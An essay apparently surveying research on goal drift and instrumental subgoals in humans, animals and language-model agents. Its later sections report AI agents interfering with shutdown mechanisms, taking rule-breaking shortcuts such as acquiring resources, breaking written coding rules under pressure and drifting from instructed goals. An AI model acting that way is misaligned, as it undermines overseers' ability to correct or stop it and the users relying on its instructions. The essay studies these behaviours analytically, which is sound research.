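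*The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) proposes that people with several active goals concentrate on means that serve all of them, because they then don't have to choose between the goals. Somebody who wants lunch can go to any restaurant, but one who also wants to see a friend will consider only restaurants near the friend's office. The preferred restaurant should then change whenever the second goal does. If people behave this way, the value of a shared means depends closely on the goals it currently serves.

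### Carrying the results over to artificial agents

Cushman and Morris's task suggests a possible fault in agents with two levels, where the upper level chooses a goal by its stored value and the lower level plans a route to it. If the upper level credits each reward to the goal it chose, even when the agent ended up somewhere else, an accidental outcome like the green state would raise the value of the wrong goal. An engineer could test for this fault by giving the agent the same task, and could fix it by crediting the state the agent reached. The human results don't show how common the fault is in programs.

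Morris et al. propose that stored values determine which options come to mind, and that planning then chooses among them. An agent built this way might keep considering a trip to the charger after its owner had cancelled every errand, but reject the trip each time. A test for detached value would have to measure what the agent gives up to recharge, much as the pigeon researchers raised the number of pecks. Counting how often it considers the trip would exaggerate the problem.

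There is less reason to expect dilution to carry over to hierarchical agents. The proposed explanation depends on links competing in human memory, whereas a planner that stores an explicit goal DAG can link a subgoal to a new parent without weakening its existing links.

The pigeons' response to free food doesn't carry over directly to artificial agents either. A well-fed pigeon wants less food, so its tokens lose value even though they can still be exchanged for the same things. A robot that gets a reward of 10 for every delivery will value the hundredth delivery as much as the first unless its designer makes the reward shrink. The fall from 236 tokens to 44 is therefore no reason to expect an artificial agent's subgoals to lose value when the agent already has enough of what they produce.

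## Tests of language-model agents

In an agent built on a language model, a program repeatedly gives the model a text called the context, carries out the action the model chooses, and adds the result to the context. The subgoals are mostly sentences in that text. The agent usually has no stored number for what a subgoal is worth, so researchers have to judge this from the agent's behaviour, as they do with pigeons.

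### Subgoals held as text

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that plan a task on a website as a sequence of subgoals and use a model to check after each one whether they have achieved it. If they haven't, the model decides whether to continue from the last success or write a new plan. In *ScopeAct* (2026), which concerns agents that operate mobile phones, one agent turns the user's request into an ordered list of subgoals with notes and sends it in a message to a second agent, which works through the list.

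*Use and Disuse* (2026) has an agent keep a stack of intentions, with the broadest purpose at the bottom and the current one at the top. Each intention has a label, a reason for pursuing it now and a condition for ending it, but no value.

A stack can't represent a shared subgoal, because each intention rests on exactly one other. If our robot used one, "charge the battery" would sit on top of "deliver the parcel", and the stack wouldn't show that the photographs need the charge too. If the owner cancelled the delivery and the robot removed everything above it, charging would disappear as well. A plain list doesn't record which goals a subgoal serves, so the robot could cross out both errands and leave "charge the battery" in place. The model may still get both cases right, since it can use the owner's messages and general knowledge about batteries, but it has to infer the connection again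 each time.

### What "weight" can mean

One measure of a subgoal's weight is the share of an agent's steps that go towards it. If the robot spends 30 of its 40 steps on charging, the share is 75%, but this may only mean that charging is slow. Another measure is whether the agent keeps pursuing the subgoal after its instructions change, but it may do so because its other goals still need the subgoal. A more informative measure is how much the agent gives up for the subgoal when the subgoal conflicts with something else.

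Even a clear change in an agent's goals isn't always a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and finds that established methods assume a system's objectives stay the same. An agent that replaces a subgoal when conditions change violates that assumption, though it may be doing its job well.

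Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that a single drift score can hide. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts, so a delivery robot might forget the delivery. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent has lost track of which object it refers to, so the robot might take the wrong parcel. Both failures can occur without any subgoal gaining value.

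Researchers can investigate why an agent drifts by changing either its context or its model's training while holding the other fixed. To test whether a subgoal's value causes the drift, they would have to change the goals that the subgoal serves.

### The trading experiments

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instructions at the start of the context set the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Profitable stocks had high emissions, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same purchase. Each step represented one quarter.

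Two scores measure drift, and both run from 0 to 1. Drift through actions is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in the wrong stocks because the agent hasn't sold them.

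In one experiment, agents told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions received emails and news articles for 30 quarters that pressured them to pursue the other goal but never told them to switch. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift through actions reached 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. More emphatic instructions significantly reduced this drift for every model.

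Another experiment comes closer to testing for detached value. The agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary step towards its real goal of cutting emissions. It was supposed to notice when the fund reached a set size and switch to cutting emissions, and the researchers observed it for ten more quarters after that point. By then profit had served its purpose, so an agent that kept pursuing it would seem to have come to value profit for its own sake.

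GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through its actions in any of 240 runs. Its only notable drift was through inaction, with a score of 0.72 under outside pressure and the longest temporary phase. All the models tended to drift more by keeping old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then changed the context to find what caused the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, most drift scores fell sharply, so length alone wasn't responsible. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Finally, they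 emptied the context at the switch, leaving only the portfolio and the original instructions. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase.

The last result shows that the extra drift came from the context, but doesn't by itself rule out that a subgoal gained weight there. Emptying the context removes both the agent's record of buying profitable stocks and anything it may have written about the importance of profit. The random strings are better evidence for copying because they express no goal.

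### Drift inherited from another agent

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. They scored the state of the portfolio in each quarter, which lets an agent return to zero if it corrects itself:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

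If 80% of the budget is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

The newer models resisted the original pressure almost completely. Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini run the fund until the model drifted, and gave its context to a newer model, which continued for ten quarters. In another test, they reversed a model's own goal by editing the original instructions after 15 quarters.

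| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of outside pressure | Newer models showed almost no drift |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini's 32-quarter temporary phase | Only GPT-5.1 reached zero drift consistently |
| Own goal reversed after 15 quarters | Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch |

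The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers did switch in the last test, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

When they took over after the temporary phase, most of the models that drifted identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had left behind. If they had come to value the temporary goal, they would have had a reason to put new money into it too, so the drift looks more like a failure to undo earlier investments. Unclear instructions may also have contributed. In the takeover after outside pressure, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only when the instructions said that the budget it had to use included existing holdings. The clarification helped most other models slightly or not at all.

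The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues tested the same models on ordering a queue of emergency-room patients. The models were instructed to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need instead. On this task, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's context. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

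### Drift towards trained values

A model's training can affect which way its goals drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming requests in a row. The agents had a written rule to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security, and in half the conditions the code contained comments supporting the other value. They tested three pairs of values in both directions, with ten runs for each condition.

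GPT-5 mini broke a rule favouring efficiency more often as comments about security accumulated, and by the ninth request it broke the rule every time. It never broke a rule requiring users' data to stay identifiable until comments argued for privacy, and then it broke the rule almost every time. When the rule protected privacy and the comments argued for more useful data, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke it. Grok Code Fast 1 did break the privacy rule under pressure, and often acknowledged this in its messages.

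The rising violation rates suggest that context matters, but it alone doesn't explain why similar pressure works better in one direction. Saebo and colleagues infer that training led the models to hold some values more strongly than others. The models may have learned to value privacy and security for their own sake, or they may expect users to want them. Neither would show that a subgoal had become independent of its parent goals. Saebo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did little to separate the possible causes.

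In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training, on the same 76 questions about topics such as shutdown and deception. They used another model to judge whether each answer contained reasoning typical of instrumentally convergent subgoals.

The share of answers containing such reasoning was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Training for success at a task therefore didn't steadily make such reasoning more common. The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% at the end. An answer that contains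 such reasoning doesn't show that the model would act on it, or that it has come to value any subgoal more.

### When a subgoal takes over the task

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as occurring when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task. In its single-agent example, the agent's first search about a film identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but the agent then makes three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

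Three of the four searches were unnecessary, so the film looks heavily overweighted when measured by share of steps, but the agent may have kept searching because it didn't notice that it already had the answer. If told that it had the answer, an agent that had mistaken its progress would stop searching, while one that valued facts about the film for their own sake would have a reason to continue.

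In their multi-agent example, a verifier that checks other agents' answers repeatedly rejects ones that already meet the requirements. This causes further rounds of revision and can turn a success into a failure. Shen and colleagues interpret this as the verifier giving too much weight to its own aim of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt.

The verifier's top-level goal is to check answers, which is only a subgoal for the group, so another round of revision may appear to the verifier to have no downside. Yudkowsky described the same mistake in a designer who gives an agent a subgoal without the reasons for it. A subgoal can therefore dominate a group of agents even if every agent weighs its own instructions correctly. Telling the verifier what the group loses through delay may fix this.

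Shen and colleagues trained an agent to watch others work and intervene when they went off course. The interventions raised a single agent's scores by an average of 6.66 points over seven sets of questions, and the scores of a group of agents with five roles by 5.34 points. These gains don't show that the agents had been overvaluing subgoals, because a well-timed reminder would also help a forgetful agent.

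### Avoiding shutdown

Staying switched on may be a subgoal that many goals share, since an agent can rarely finish a task after being shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) confirms a 2025 finding that some leading models sometimes interfere with a shutdown mechanism so that they can complete a task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers another explanation, which is that the models were told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. When the instructions told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to allow shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they also said that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied immediately in all 1,000. It still complied every time when the researchers told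 it that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clarified instructions.

In a further experiment, each model received the request to shut down only after finishing its task, and all three models complied every time. This was a small withdrawal test, since staying on no longer served a goal once the task was finished. The result is consistent with a subgoal whose value came from the task, and there was no sign of detached value. But staying on had only one known parent goal here, so the experiment can't show what happens when a subgoal has several. Gemini's output also often questioned whether the situation was a test.

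Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that much of the interference that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4, one of the thirteen models tested. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the interference rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

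A commenter on Google DeepMind's write-up objects that compliance with clear instructions doesn't refute the instrumental explanation, since a model might recognise that staying on would help with its task and still give more weight to an explicit order. Another participant replies that narrow instrumental reasoning, that shutdown would prevent this particular task, can explain the results without a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. The first commenter answers that a subgoal is convergent because it is useful in many such narrow cases.

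I find the narrow reading the better supported of the two, mainly because the models complied once the task was over.

 The reading fits the evidence from that experiment, though the other experiments leave room for a mild preference for staying on.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is similarly cautious about two other studies of self-preservation. Both placed models in dramatic situations, so their results can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario.

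Such behaviour is less common in more ordinary situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The shortcuts included acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs.

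Shortcut use rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matching baseline when the approved procedure couldn't succeed. Stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect. The increase is roughly what we would expect from marginal value, since a shortcut is worth more when a good substitute disappears. However, each shortcut served only one task, so the experiment doesn't show whether serving several tasks would have made a shortcut more attractive.

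### Withdrawing a language-model agent's goals

None of these experiments varied how many parent goals a subgoal had or withdrew those goals one at a time. Three benchmarks from 2026 come closer by changing the user's request partway through a task.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks such as programming and mathematics problems into conversations in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks when they received the final request at once, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. The length of the conversation explained little of the loss. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single request, 0.734 for a conversation of matching length without changes, and 0.469 for one with changes.

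In another test, keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and supplying a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. Zhang and colleagues suggest that conclusions drawn from a requirement can remain in the conversation after the requirement is withdrawn. Our robot might similarly delete the photographs from its list of errands but keep a route past the building site. A subgoal held as text can therefore remain after its parent goal is gone, without having any value of its own. The overall scores don't show how often this happened, since an agent can also fail by missing the new requirement.

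Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, interrupted six models during tasks on websites. When the user corrected a mistake in the request, agents that were not told almost always failed. When the user withdrew a detail, agents that were not told did much better, so success after a withdrawal is weak evidence that an agent dropped the detail. A withdrawal test needs tasks where continuing as before leads to a visibly worse result.

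*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) comes closest to testing a goal DAG. The agent's plan records which results each step uses, and several later steps can use the same result. Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now asks for somewhere near the airport. The rating requirement hasn't changed, but the filtered list is out of date because it was drawn from hotels in the old location. Chowdhury proves that an agent that looks only at each step's own requirement can't always avoid both outdated results and unnecessary work.

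On 188 artificial plans, GPT-4o achieved 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 outdated results when it judged each step separately. When it only had to identify the kind of change the user had made, and an ordinary program worked out the consequences, it achieved all the savings and reused no outdated results. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also achieved all the savings this way.

But Chowdhury's test concerns whether a result is still valid, not whether it is still worth having. If the owner cancels the delivery, the battery stays full, but the value of the next charge depends on the remaining errands. To measure that value, researchers could give the same model one, three or ten errands that need a charge, cancel them one at a time, and record how much the agent will give up to recharge. They could also restart the agent before each choice with only the current errands in its context,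 so that it can't copy its earlier trips to the dock.
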